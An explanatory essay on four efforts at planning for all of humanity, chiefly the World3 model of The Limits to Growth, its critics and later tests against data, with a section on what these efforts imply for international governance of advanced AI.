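# Long-range planning for all of humanity and what it implies for advanced AI

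## Four attempts to plan for all of humanity

Long-range planning for humanity means looking decades ahead on behalf of everyone and trying to act on the findings. Four attempts are especially well known. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) reported the results of a computer model of the world sponsored by the Club of Rome, a private association. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has reviewed climate science for governments since 1988. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Since the turn of the century, the United Nations (UN) has set numbered development goals for the whole world, covering poverty, health, schooling and much else. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance now look to such efforts as possible models for handling far more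 capable AI systems.

Planning for all of humanity covers the whole world, looks decades ahead, and is meant to get somebody to act. A national five-year plan is too narrow in scope, an appeal for famine relief has too short a horizon, and an astronomer's estimate of when the Sun will burn out isn't meant to prompt action. "Planning" is a loose term here, since nobody behind the four efforts could command the world to do anything, and most of them never tried to.

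*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues) includes a graph that shows how unusual this outlook is. One axis runs from the family to the whole world, and the other runs from next week to the lifetime of one's children and beyond. Most people worry about their families and the near future, because food, work and safety leave little time for anything else. Very few think about the distant future of the whole world. The case for doing so is that wider or longer-term events can undo careful work close to home, as when an international war destroys a well-kept farm.

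### The four cases

In April 1968 the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei and Alexander King, a science official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gathered thirty people from ten countries at a scientific academy in Rome. The meeting reached no consensus, but according to *History of the Club of Rome* (Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf, 2026), it left a core group whose members shared a global perspective, a long view and a belief that the world's economic, environmental and political troubles are all connected. Two years later Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered to study these connected troubles by computer. The Volkswagen Foundation gave $200,000, and a team under Dennis Meadows spent two years simulating population, industrial output, food, natural resources and pollution up to a century ahead. They produced a model,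 World3, and a short book about it for general readers, which sold hundreds of thousands of copies within months.

The book's central finding was a projection of what would follow if its model's assumptions held, rather than a forecast of what would happen. Meadows and colleagues concluded that if the growth trends of the time continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years, most probably followed by a sudden decline in population and industrial capacity. They added that people could alter those trends, and that starting early would improve the chances. Their stated purpose was to open a debate.

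Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set up the IPCC in 1988. That December, the UN General Assembly asked it to review the science of climate change, the social and economic effects, the possible responses, and what a future climate treaty might contain. The panel does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists read the published literature and write an assessment, a structured review of what is known. For the fourth assessment, according to a statement by the IPCC (2010), 450 lead authors from 130 countries worked with 800 contributing authors, and more than 2,500 reviewers sent in over 90,000 comments. Governments then approve the summary word by word. Much of the reports' material on the coming decades rests on scenarios, which are internally consistent descriptions of possible futures, usually without probabilities attached.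 The panel has completed six assessments. In its own history, the IPCC credits the first, in 1990, with a decisive role in the creation of the UN climate convention, though it is not a neutral judge of its own influence.

Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol under UNEP and adopted it on 16 September 1987. It took effect on 1 January 1989, and InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, now lists 198 parties. According to IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the modest first version required industrialised countries to freeze and then halve their production and use of the five most common chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, then widespread in refrigerators and spray cans) by 2000, and to freeze production of three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries got ten extra years for each step. They had argued that they needed the same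 chemicals for their own development and that industrialised countries had emitted nearly all the CFCs then in the air. The parties have since extended the controls to nearly 100 substances. Although the individual deadlines are short, the treaty's horizon is long. According to UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol*, the ozone layer should recover by the middle of this century, some sixty years after the first signatures, if countries keep to the treaty.

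The UN goals began with a summit in September 2000, where world leaders adopted the Millennium Declaration, a long text full of promises. The General Assembly asked Secretary-General Kofi Annan for a plan to carry it out, and Annan asked Michael Doyle, one of his assistant secretaries-general, to extract the promises about development. According to an account published by the think tank Brookings, Doyle's team picked out 18 commitments, labelled them targets and sorted them under eight headings, which became the Millennium Development Goals. *The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, a chronological history, says more about an earlier list drawn up by the OECD's aid committee, and about negotiations in 2001 in which that committee, the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund turned the older list into the new one. The two accounts differ on where the goals came from, but in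 both, officials settled the final list after the summit. A second set, the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, runs to 2030. Member states adopted it without a vote in the 2015 General Assembly resolution *Transforming our world*. Each set covers only about fifteen years, so the goals meet the condition of a decades-long horizon less clearly than the other cases do, and mainly because the second set continued from the first.

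The Montreal Protocol is the only one of the four that is binding law. It sets measurable obligations with deadlines for rich and poor countries alike, and has a procedure for dealing with countries that miss them. The UN goals are political commitments. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation, so no government breaks international law by missing a target. *The Limits to Growth* had no official standing.

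The IPCC describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and its formal principles hold that reports "should be neutral with respect to policy". In practice, informing governments is hard to separate from advising them, because the General Assembly asked for response strategies and treaty elements from the start, and an expert comparison of options will favour some over others. But the panel leaves the choice to governments, and any duty to cut emissions comes from separate climate treaties. This difference in legal force affects what can count as success. An inspector can check whether a country has met its CFC limit, but scenarios impose no obligations, so the Club's model and the IPCC's reports can only be judged fairly by whether they were sound and whether anyone used them.

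### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Non-binding advice works only if people accept it and act on it, and much scientific advice fails at that point. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), by the political scientist David Cash and several colleagues, reports that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when the information combines credibility, relevance to decisions (their word is "salience") and legitimacy. These three qualities are the tests for all four cases.

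*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, an earlier working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), introduces the tests one at a time through a simple example. When one scientist advises one decision-maker, the main danger is that the advice is irrelevant because it answers a question the decision-maker does not have. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision-maker must choose whom to believe, so credibility matters too. Legitimacy becomes important when there are more decision-makers with different interests, because each will want to know who framed the problem, whose concerns were heard and who chose the experts. A party that finds the process unfair may reject a finding that is both correct and useful.

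Information is credible to people who see it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Few users can check that themselves, so they rely on proxies such as the reputation of the people involved and the organisation's record. Information is relevant if it bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time and at the right scale. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rains will start as well as how much will fall. A process is legitimate if the people it affects accept that it was fair and took their values and circumstances into account. Each audience makes these three judgements for itself, so the US Congress can accept a document that farmers in Zimbabwe reject.

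Cash and colleagues give an example of failure on each of two tests. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review of the 1990s, addressed questions that held little interest for the governments it was meant to serve, and they largely ignored it. The early IPCC worked hard to be credible, using peer review and vetting participants, but members from developing countries began to object that the process included too few of their scientists and too little of their point of view. Fixing one weakness can also create another. Involving officials helps experts ask useful questions but may lead outsiders to suspect that politics has shaped the science, while excluding officials protects the science but makes the answers less likely to be useful to them.

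*The Limits to Growth* had a better argument for its credibility than for its legitimacy. It used a formal model, which puts every assumption in writing where critics can attack it, and nobody can do that with the mental models politicians otherwise rely on. But the Club of Rome had about seventy members of twenty-five nationalities, none of them in public office, and no government or electorate had asked them to speak for humanity.

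The tests have their own weaknesses. *Volcano alert level systems* says the 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies, but the cases in the working paper cover subjects such as American water management, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries, all far smaller in scale than the planet. Cash and colleagues also say that each quality must reach a minimum level, without specifying it. *From regional climate models to usable information* has the same problem when it asks for information that is credible "enough", relevant enough and legitimate enough. Without defined minimums, it is easier to explain a failure afterwards than to predict one. Because the tests are about information, they also fit the IPCC better than a treaty, where one must ask whether governments keep their word as well.

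### What a transition to advanced AI means

Advanced AI means AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as human experts. The transition to advanced AI is the period in which such systems go from not existing to doing a large share of the world's work, while laws, armies, companies and labour markets adapt or fail to adapt. The definition includes AI research because a system that can help build its successor may shorten the time society has to adapt.

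One argument for coordinating this transition internationally is that harm crosses borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at the AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI, point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that a country can regulate its own developers well and still suffer from an accident or a misused system elsewhere. They also expect governments that fear a rival will pull ahead to hold back from regulation, which is a reason to act together. Their third concern is that countries without computing power or trained people may get little from the technology unless someone arranges access for them. They propose several international bodies, including an expert commission on frontier AI, for which they cite the IPCC as a precedent.

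The pace of the technology makes all of this harder. By 2023, as Ho and colleagues noted, AI systems could already write software, reinvent dangerous chemicals and solve basic problems in synthetic biology, and later systems are much more capable. The same paper cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Treaties move more slowly. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If the estimated trend held for those eleven years, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 300,000. A treaty need not take as long as Kyoto did, since the Montreal Protocol entered into force less than sixteen months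 after it was adopted, but even that is a long time in AI development.

Some people who want AI governed do not want one world body to do it. Cihon and colleagues say a central institution would have more authority and would spare poorer countries the cost of sending delegates to dozens of separate meetings. But they warn that it could be slow to create and hard to reform, and that companies would find one body easier to capture than many. It would also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. For example, the negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Cihon and colleagues think a badly designed central body could be worse than a patchwork of separate ones.

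### The limits of four cases

Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, especially if they are famous. Plans become famous because they visibly worked, as the Montreal Protocol did, or because they caused controversy, as *The Limits to Growth* did. Plans that governments ignored, like the Global Biodiversity Assessment, are forgotten. The sample therefore probably makes long-range planning look more influential than it usually is.

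The cases are also less varied than they seem. Three of them mainly concern the environment, a physical system that works the same way however long negotiations last, whereas AI changes during negotiations, partly in response to what the delegates decide. The four cases are also not fully separate. UNEP helped found the IPCC and houses the secretariat of the ozone treaty. Industry replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase those down too. Because experience in one case has influenced another, the same lesson drawn from two of them may be weaker evidence than two independent findings.

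The most serious gap is that none of the four dealt with a technology that could give its owner a decisive military or economic lead. A country that made more CFCs than its neighbours sold more refrigerators, but it gained no power over other countries. Cihon and colleagues observe that central regimes for new technologies are hard to build when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when private companies know far more than governments. They judge that AI meets both conditions. Nuclear technology is a closer comparison in this respect, and Ho and colleagues list nuclear precedents for some of their proposals. These include the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Atomic Development Authority, which was proposed after the Second World War as an international owner of dangerous nuclear technology but was never created.

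## The computer model behind The Limits to Growth

The Club of Rome was convinced that the world's troubles were connected, but at first it had no method for studying them together. In the summer of 1970 the Club met in Bern and then held a two-week conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Jay Forrester presented a rough model of the whole world. He used system dynamics, a technique he and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had developed over about thirty years. A system dynamics model consists of stocks (such as the number of people or factories), flows that add to or drain the stocks, feedback loops through which a stock affects its own flows, and delays.

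The presentation persuaded the Club to go ahead with a full study, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for it. Forrester published his prototype in 1971 as *World Dynamics*. Meanwhile Dennis Meadows and a team of sixteen others, more than half of them Americans, expanded it into World3. They used published research and specialists' advice to list which things in the world affect which, then put a number or a curve on each link. Where they had no worldwide figures, they used local ones. World3 has about a hundred causal links and treats the world as a single place, without countries, trade, migration or politics.

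### Five sectors and their loops

World3 has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Growth comes from the first two. More people have more children, who later have children of their own. Factories and machines produce goods, including more factories and machines. Meadows and colleagues calculated that in 1970 the world's population was growing by 2.1% a year, fast enough to double in 33 years, and industrial output by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten. Deaths and the wearing out of machines slow this growth, but in 1970 births far outnumbered deaths, and new machines were added much faster than old ones wore out.

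The other three sectors hold growth back. The team estimated that at most 3.2 billion hectares of land were suitable for farming, and that people already cultivated the better half of it. Harvests depend on that land and on the tractors, fertiliser and irrigation that industry supplies. When food per person falls, society moves investment from industry to farming, and if that is not enough, the death rate rises.

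The team modeled minerals and fuels as a single stock, large enough to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. The remaining resources become harder to extract as the stock shrinks. Extraction takes 5% of industrial capital until about half the stock is gone, but 60% by the time only a quarter remains (Turner 2008, *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*). This leaves less capital to replace worn-out machinery elsewhere.

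Pollution in World3 means substances that last for decades and spread around the globe, such as lead, mercury and some pesticides. As they build up, they shorten lives and reduce harvests.

Many of the links in the model are curves. Extra food adds years to the lives of hungry people but almost nothing to the lives of the well fed. As incomes rise, each person's use of metals climbs steeply at first and then barely increases, a pattern the team took from the history of steel and copper use in the United States. Parents also want fewer children as they grow richer, but the team assumed that this change takes a generation or two.

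### How growth uses up a stock

Suppose the world has 1,000 units of a metal and uses 10 a year. If use stays constant, the metal lasts 100 years. If use instead grows by 3% a year, the total used after t years is (10/0.03) × (e^(0.03t) − 1). Setting this equal to 1,000 gives e^(0.03t) = 4, so the metal lasts ln(4)/0.03, or about 46 years.

If geologists find another 1,000 units, the 4 becomes a 7, and the metal lasts ln(7)/0.03 years, or about 65. Doubling the stock adds only 19 years because by year 46 the world is using 40 units a year. Doubling the original 46 years would take five times the original stock.

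Meadows and colleagues used the general version of this formula, ln(rs + 1)/r, where r is the annual growth rate of use and s is the number of years the stock would last if use stayed at its current rate. Known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years if use had stayed constant. With use growing by 2.6% a year, they would have lasted 95 years, and reserves five times as large would have lasted 154 years.

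### Why delay leads to overshoot and collapse

If people noticed a limit early and could respond at once, growth would slow and level off below it without disaster. Disasters in World3 come from the delay between an action and its visible effects.

If a pollutant's emissions grow by 3% a year and its harm takes 20 years to appear, annual emissions will have risen by about 80% by the time people first see the harm from a given year's emissions. The effects of the years in between are still to come, so the harm will keep growing for another 20 years even if governments freeze emissions that day. The delay would matter much less if emissions were constant, because the harm people could see would match what they were currently emitting. Meadows and colleagues compared the situation to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, where the only safe response is to slow down.

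The Limits to Growth also simulates a real case, the insecticide DDT. In the simulation, worldwide use began to fall in 1970 and reached zero in 2000, but the amount of DDT in fish kept rising for more than ten years and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995. Population can likewise keep growing for as long as 70 years after couples begin to have only enough children to replace themselves, because so many future parents have already been born.

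Delay explains why growth passes a limit, but collapse also requires the excess to damage whatever supports the population. Without that damage, a population that outgrows its food supply could shrink back to a sustainable size and stay there. But when too many goats strip a pasture, the soil washes away and the land can then feed fewer goats than before. In World3, the overshoot uses up minerals and erodes farmland. It also leaves farms and hospitals dependent on an industrial system that can no longer maintain itself.

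### The twelve runs

The team published twelve runs of the model, each covering 1900 to 2100. In the order of the book, they were:

| Run | What the team assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No major change (the "standard run") | Collapse from resource shortage |
| 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution |
| 3 | Run 2, with recycling that cuts resource use per unit of output to a quarter | Collapse from pollution |
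| 4 | Run 3, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Collapse from food shortage |
| 5 | Run 4, with crop yields doubled | Collapse from pollution |
| 6 | Run 4, with perfect birth control | Food crisis about 20 years later than in run 4 |
| 7 | Run 4, with both higher yields and birth control ("comprehensive technology") | Food, resource and pollution crises together, before 2100 |
| 8 | Constant population from 1975, no other change | Industrial collapse from resource shortage |
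| 9 | Constant population from 1975 and constant industrial capital from 1985 | Stability, then decline from resource shortage |
| 10 | Constant population and capital, cleaner technology, more services and better care of soil | Stability |
| 11 | Run 10, with voluntary two-child families and a gradual end to industrial growth ("stabilized world") | Stability with a larger population |
| 12 | Run 11, starting in 2000 instead of 1975 | Heavier pollution and severely depleted resources |

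In the standard run, 95% of the resources are still in the ground in 1970. Growth then consumes them so quickly that extraction takes a growing share of capital. Eventually new investment no longer covers wear and tear, and industry starts to shrink. Agriculture and health services decline too, because they depend on industry for fertiliser, energy and equipment. The population keeps rising for a while, then falls as the death rate climbs. Turner dates this collapse to around the middle of the 21st century, although the modelling team left the vertical scales off its graphs to discourage readers from taking exact values from them.

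Doubling the resources made so little difference because the rate of use keeps growing. If use grows by 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at the current rate lasts 60, and one that would last 500 years lasts 76. In World3, those extra years of industrial growth produce more pollution than the environment can absorb. The fifth run failed in a similar way. Each unit of output caused a quarter as much pollution, but industry grew until its output was four times as high.

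The stable runs needed limits on growth as well as better technology. In the tenth, average income settled at about $1,800 a year, roughly the European level of the time and half the American one. People were less well off in the eleventh because it relied on couples choosing to have two children, and the population grew for decades before it levelled off. In the last run, the changes began only in 2000, and during the 25 years of delay the world used about as many resources as it did in the 125 years after 1975 in the run before.

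Meadows and colleagues wrote repeatedly that none of these graphs was a prediction. They added that each was meaningful only up to the point where growth stopped, since nobody knew how people would behave during a collapse. But the book also says, much more boldly, that without major change growth "will certainly stop within the next century". Readers who remembered only that sentence were recalling a real claim, though a conditional one. Decades later, Turner found critics still repeating the false claim that the book had predicted a collapse before 2000.

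### Measurement without data

In December 1973 the economist William Nordhaus published "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", a critique of Forrester's book. Ugo Bardi, who wrote a history of the dispute, concludes that Nordhaus was also attacking the Meadows study. Nordhaus confirmed this about fifteen months later in *World Modelling from the Bottom Up* (1975), where he cited the earlier article for his objections to both models and remarked that the models struck many people as "basically computer games".

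The link between pollution and life expectancy illustrates the complaint. Hardly any worldwide data existed, so the team drew a curve by judgement. They assumed that ten times the 1970 level of pollution would have almost no effect on how long people live and that a hundred times the level would have a large one. They argued that leaving pollution out would be a worse guess, because it would amount to assuming no effect at all. They also tried other plausible curves, and because the model still grew and collapsed in much the same way, they argued that the structure of the loops mattered more than the numbers.

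Nordhaus wanted a more demanding test, in which the modeller gives each uncertain number a range of values with probabilities attached and then works out the resulting range of outcomes. Trying alternatives for one curve at a time, as the team described doing, does not show what happens when several guesses are wrong together. The team also said it had chosen the most optimistic figure in every doubtful case, but Nordhaus thought words such as "optimistic" and "conservative" meant little unless the modeller could say how likely the better and worse cases were. He suspected that his test would be too expensive to run on a world model with hundreds or thousands of parameters, and he concluded that such models were too big to evaluate.

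Cheaper computing has weakened that last point. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues repeatedly ran an updated World3 while adjusting up to 35 parameters, though they mainly wanted to fit the data better, not to produce the probability distribution Nordhaus had asked for.

Critics also disagreed about how sensitive the model was. At a conference in Austria in October 1974, one speaker dismissed World3 because small changes in its parameters led to very different results. Nordhaus rejected this objection because nothing guarantees that human affairs are stable. But in at least one important case, according to Turner, the team's own tests found that large errors in the cost of extraction hardly changed the date at which resources became expensive, as long as use kept growing by about 4% a year. This is because, under steady growth, even a very large error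 in the stock shifts the date by only a few decades, as the example of the metal shows. The result depends on resource use continuing to grow, which many economists doubted.

### Prices and invention

When something becomes scarce, its price rises, and people then use less of it, look for more and invent substitutes. Economists complained that World3 left most of this out. Researchers at the University of Sussex raised a related objection in *Models of Doom* (1973), edited by Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda and Keith Pavitt. They argued that population and industry in World3 grow every year while technology improves only in single jumps. When they let resource supplies and pollution control also improve a little every year, they could put off the collapse indefinitely.

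In the example of the metal, a single fourfold improvement in efficiency, like the ones in the team's technology runs, extends the life of the stock from 46 years to about 85. If efficiency instead improves steadily, so that the metal needed per unit of output falls by 3% a year while output grows by 3% a year, total use stays at 10 units a year and the stock lasts 100 years. If the metal needed per unit falls by 4% a year, total use shrinks by about 1% a year and the stock never runs out. The dispute is about whether efficiency can improve faster than output grows, and for how long. World3 could not settle it, because the modellers chose the rate of improvement themselves.

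The Meadows team had several answers. It had built a separate model of a single metal that included rising prices, better mining technology and substitution. In that model, a supply that would last 400 years at current use ran out after 125. That was longer than the simple formula gives, but doubling the supply added only 20 years. The team also pointed out that each improvement tends to cost more than the last. To raise world food production by 34% between 1951 and 1966, farmers increased their yearly spending on tractors by 63%, their investment in nitrate fertiliser by 146% and their use of pesticides by 300%. A sugar factory would pay a hundred times as much to remove all the organic waste from its water as to remove 30% of it.

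The Meadows team replied to the Sussex group in the American edition of *Models of Doom*, arguing that the two sides differed about humanity's place in nature as well as about the model. They had a good case that progress is neither free nor instant, but they had not shown that it must be too slow. The Club of Rome gave a weaker answer to early readers who raised the point. It said that new technology would probably come too late and would in any case only delay the crisis, which assumed what was in dispute.

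### The Bariloche model and the question of inequality

Other critics cared less about whether growth could continue than about who would have to give it up. The economist Robert Solow asked whether billions of Asians and Africans could be expected to live forever at roughly their current standard while rich countries stayed at theirs. The economist Henry Wallich called the end of growth "an upper-income baby", according to an article reprinted in Creative Computing (1976). The Meadows team admitted that a world without growth might not share its income fairly, but thought a growing world was even less likely to. The Club's executive committee wrote that if rich countries proposed a general freeze, others would take it as "a final act of neocolonialism". It said rich countries should slow down first and help poor ones to advance.

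A group of Latin American scholars thought the problem lay deeper than policy, in the model itself. After seeing early results from World3 at a meeting in Rio de Janeiro, they asked the Fundación Bariloche, a research institute in Argentina, to build an alternative. The Club paid for a feasibility study, and Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for the rest. Amílcar Herrera, who directed the work, explained its reasoning in *Latin American World Model*, the conference proceedings edited by Bruckmann (1976). He argued that almost two-thirds of humanity already lived in misery, so for most people the catastrophe was already happening. He held that the main obstacles to a decent life for all were the distribution of power between and within countries, and that physical limits came second, at least for the foreseeable future. He also denied that projections are neutral, because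 extending present trends for a century means choosing to treat the present social order as fixed.

World3 can be criticized for taking unequal distribution as given. Its links between food and death rates rest on world averages that reflect the inequality of the time. In the tenth run, for example, the team noticed that some people would go hungry if the usual inequalities persisted, so they moved more capital into farming to produce enough food for everyone. They did not test what would happen if people shared the existing food more equally.

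The Bariloche group worked backwards from a goal. They asked how soon each region could meet four basic needs: at least 3,000 calories a day per person, twelve years of schooling for at least 98% of children, a home of 50 square metres for each family, and good health. For each year, the program calculated which policy gave the highest life expectancy. Once a region had met its basic needs, the calculation also gave weight to other consumption. The published model, by Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues (1976), ran to 2060 and included the transfers of resources that poor regions would need.

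Nordhaus, who also reviewed the Bariloche model, found it a clear improvement on World3 and was persuaded that the basic needs of the poor should come first, but he did not think anyone could yet use it to guide policy. The model optimized one year at a time, without regard for later years, so the group had to keep investment between 21% and 25% of national income until a region had met its needs. Otherwise the model would have consumed everything at once. Some results for Africa and Asia without foreign aid still reminded Nordhaus of a society that consumes all it has and then fails. The group also assumed no technological progress in the economy, which was even more pessimistic than the assumption that critics had attacked in World3. The Bariloche model showed that people in another part of the world, using similar tools, would ask a different question, but given these weaknesses it did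 not show that physical limits were unimportant.

In *El estudio del futuro y de la supervivencia del hombre*, Jaguaribe describes a second model that grew out of the same criticisms. Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel, a member of the Club's executive committee, broadly followed the Meadows approach but divided the world into regions. Jaguaribe, who had served on the Bariloche committee, thought the original study's great omission was how societies would react to the physical and demographic disasters it predicted.

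### What a private club could claim

The Club of Rome was in no position to judge how far the rest of the world agreed with it. It planned never to exceed a hundred members, and all six people on its executive committee worked in Western Europe, Japan or the United States. Before publication, the committee showed a draft to about forty people, most of them Club members, and presented the findings at meetings in Moscow and Rio. It reported questions and criticisms but "no substantial disagreement" with the study's outlook. Yet a meeting in Rio led the Latin Americans to start building a rival model. (Herrera dates the meeting to 1970 and the Club to 1971, but they seem to mean the same one.)

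The Limits to Growth also left out the model's equations, even though the team had claimed that formal models were open to scrutiny. The full technical description did not appear until 1974, so for two years most readers had to judge World3 from a summary.

Any private group may publish a calculation and issue a warning, and the Club of Rome helped pay for a reply from people who disagreed with its study. But the Club's executive committee went much further in a commentary printed with the study, calling for a world strategy, the redirection of society away from growth, and significant change within the decade. Those are decisions about who should have less of what. A good model does not give its sponsors the right to make them, and neither do the book's sales, which Dartmouth College puts at more than 10 million copies in 28 languages.

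### Later versions

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and Jørgen Randers, three of the original authors, revised the model twice. In *Beyond the Limits* (1992) they concluded that humanity was already using many resources and releasing many pollutants faster than the planet could sustain. Nordhaus (1992) returned to the argument that year and attributed the eager reception of *The Limits to Growth* partly to its timing, since it came out amid alarm about population and pollution, and soon afterwards oil prices soared and growth in the rich countries slowed.

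The 2004 version, *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update*, came closer to answering the critics. According to Nebel and colleagues, it added a sector in which technology adapts, an index of human welfare and a measure of humanity's ecological footprint. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Gaya Herrington explains that the comprehensive technology run no longer ends in outright collapse. Welfare still declines, though more moderately, because new technology becomes so expensive that it takes resources away from farming, health and education. Herrington also compared this version with real data, as Turner had done with the first.

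In 2022 the Club and several research institutes published *Earth for All*, a book based on a new system dynamics model called Earth4All. Randers was again a co-author. The book compares a "Too Little Too Late" scenario, in which the world carries on roughly as before, with a "Giant Leap" scenario, in which governments act quickly on poverty, inequality, the position of women, food and energy. The biggest change from World3 is that Earth4All includes inequality and its political effects. In the model, widening gaps between rich and poor raise social tension and reduce trust, which makes it harder for governments to deal with long-term problems such as climate change.

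## How well old projections matched what happened

The projections in *The Limits to Growth* start in 1970, so researchers can now compare them with more than fifty years of data. Climate projections of about the same age have matched the data better.

### Scoring a projection

A researcher scores a projection by choosing a real statistic for each quantity in the model, matching the two in a starting year and measuring how far they diverge afterward. Only data from after the model was built make a fair test. The Meadows team tuned World3 to data from 1900 to 1970, so a good match in those years is no evidence that the model is right.

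Tests of World3 use the gap in level in the latest year, the gap in the recent rate of change, and an error measure for the whole period called the normalised root mean square deviation:

E = √(Σ(m − d)² / N) ÷ (Σd / N)

Here m is the model's value in a given year, d is the observed value and N is the number of years. Squaring the differences between m and d keeps overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out. Dividing by the average observed value lets researchers compare errors in quantities with different units, such as people and tonnes of grain. If the observed value is always 10 and the model always gives 11, E is 0.1.

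A projection's accuracy while a curve is rising is weak evidence that it has the turning point right. In the example of the metal whose use grows by 3% a year, a stock of 1,000 units lasts 46 years and a stock of 2,000 lasts 65, but annual use is identical in both cases until year 46. A researcher who checked in year 40 would find no error in either projection, although the metal would run out in six years in one and 25 in the other. World3 has the same problem, because extraction stays cheap until about half the resources are gone. Data from before that point test the model's account of growth but barely test the mechanism that ends it.

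### World3 against the data

In 2008 Turner made the first full comparison, using data for 1970 to 2000 and three of the twelve runs: the standard run, comprehensive technology and the stabilized world. The standard run came closest. By 2000 it was within about 5% of the real figure for food per person and within 15% for industrial output per person. The comprehensive technology run overestimated health and education services by 35% when Turner measured them by electricity use and by 80% when he measured them by literacy.

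Some of this agreement was luck. The standard run matched world population closely, but real birth rates and death rates had both fallen faster than in the model, and the two errors cancelled out. The evidence on resource depletion, which causes the collapse in the standard run, was ambiguous. Turner counted only fossil fuels, and experts' estimates of the original stock ranged from 60,000 to 150,000 exajoules. The share remaining followed the standard run under the low estimate and the comprehensive technology scenario under the high one.

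Turner updated the comparison in 2012 and again found the standard run closest. In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, Turner (2014) then dated the changes that run implied. Industrial output per person would start to fall steeply in about 2015, the death rate would rise from about 2020, and the population would shrink by half a billion per decade from about 2030. Turner also asked whether the 2008 financial crisis was an early sign of the collapse, although the industrial data in the comparison stopped in 2007. The economist John Quiggin (2014), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, thought 2015 was "a pretty big call" because it was less than four months away.

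Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) used the 2004 version of the model and ten variables. It tested four scenarios, Turner's three plus the run with doubled resources. A scenario scored a point on a variable if it was the closest to the data and fell within 20% for the level and for E, and within 50% for the rate of change. Tied scenarios each got the point. Comprehensive technology scored seven points, doubled resources six, the standard run four and the stabilized world three.

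Herrington could not determine which of the two best-matching scenarios, doubled resources or comprehensive technology, fit better, because they barely diverge before 2020, when the data ended. Of the two, only doubled resources ends in collapse. Small changes could also alter the scores. For example, comprehensive technology scored best on human welfare only because its rate of change was off by 40%, which was within the tolerance, while two other scenarios were off by 62% and 67%.

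The standard run's lead did not last even on the original model. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), the thesis behind Herrington's article, repeated Turner's test with the same 1972 scenarios and variables (Branderhorst is Herrington's earlier surname). In Turner's 2014 comparison, the standard run was closest on six variables and comprehensive technology on three. In the thesis, which used a few more years of data and some different statistics, the standard run was closest on three and comprehensive technology on four.

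### Fitting the model to the data

Nebel and colleagues went further and changed the model's parameters to fit the data better. Their program tried about 60 values for one parameter, kept the best, moved on to the next, and went through all 35 repeatedly until the error stopped falling. To get a single score, they multiplied the error for each of eight data series by a weight, w, that reflected how far they trusted the data, and took the average:

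Total error = (w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w₈E₈) / 8

| Data series | Weight | Error, standard run | Error, refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.0 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Food per person | 0.7 | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Human welfare | 0.7 | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.7 | 0.462 | 0.343 |
| Industrial output | 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Pollution | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.757 |
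| Services per person | 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Published total | | 0.332 | 0.272 |

Refitting the model reduced the published total error by 18%. Applying the formula to the table's rounded errors gives slightly higher totals, 0.338 and 0.281. The refitted model still projected a collapse caused by resource shortages, with most peaks higher and some a few years later. Nebel and colleagues called the standard run "alarmingly consistent" with recent data.

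The table supports that phrase less strongly than the totals suggest. For five of the eight series, including food, the team compared yearly growth rates instead of levels, so an error above 1 for food means the typical miss was larger than the average growth rate. Refitting also worsened the fit for food, resources and welfare, and doubled the error for welfare.

Several of the statistics are poor substitutes for World3's variables. The team used carbon dioxide in the air to represent all long-lived pollutants and an education index to represent all services. For resources it used fossil fuel consumption, which measures how fast the world burns fuel but not how much is left. The program therefore had to estimate the remaining stock from the other curves, although that stock largely determines when the collapse comes. The estimate changed when the team began the search with a different starting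 value for the stock.

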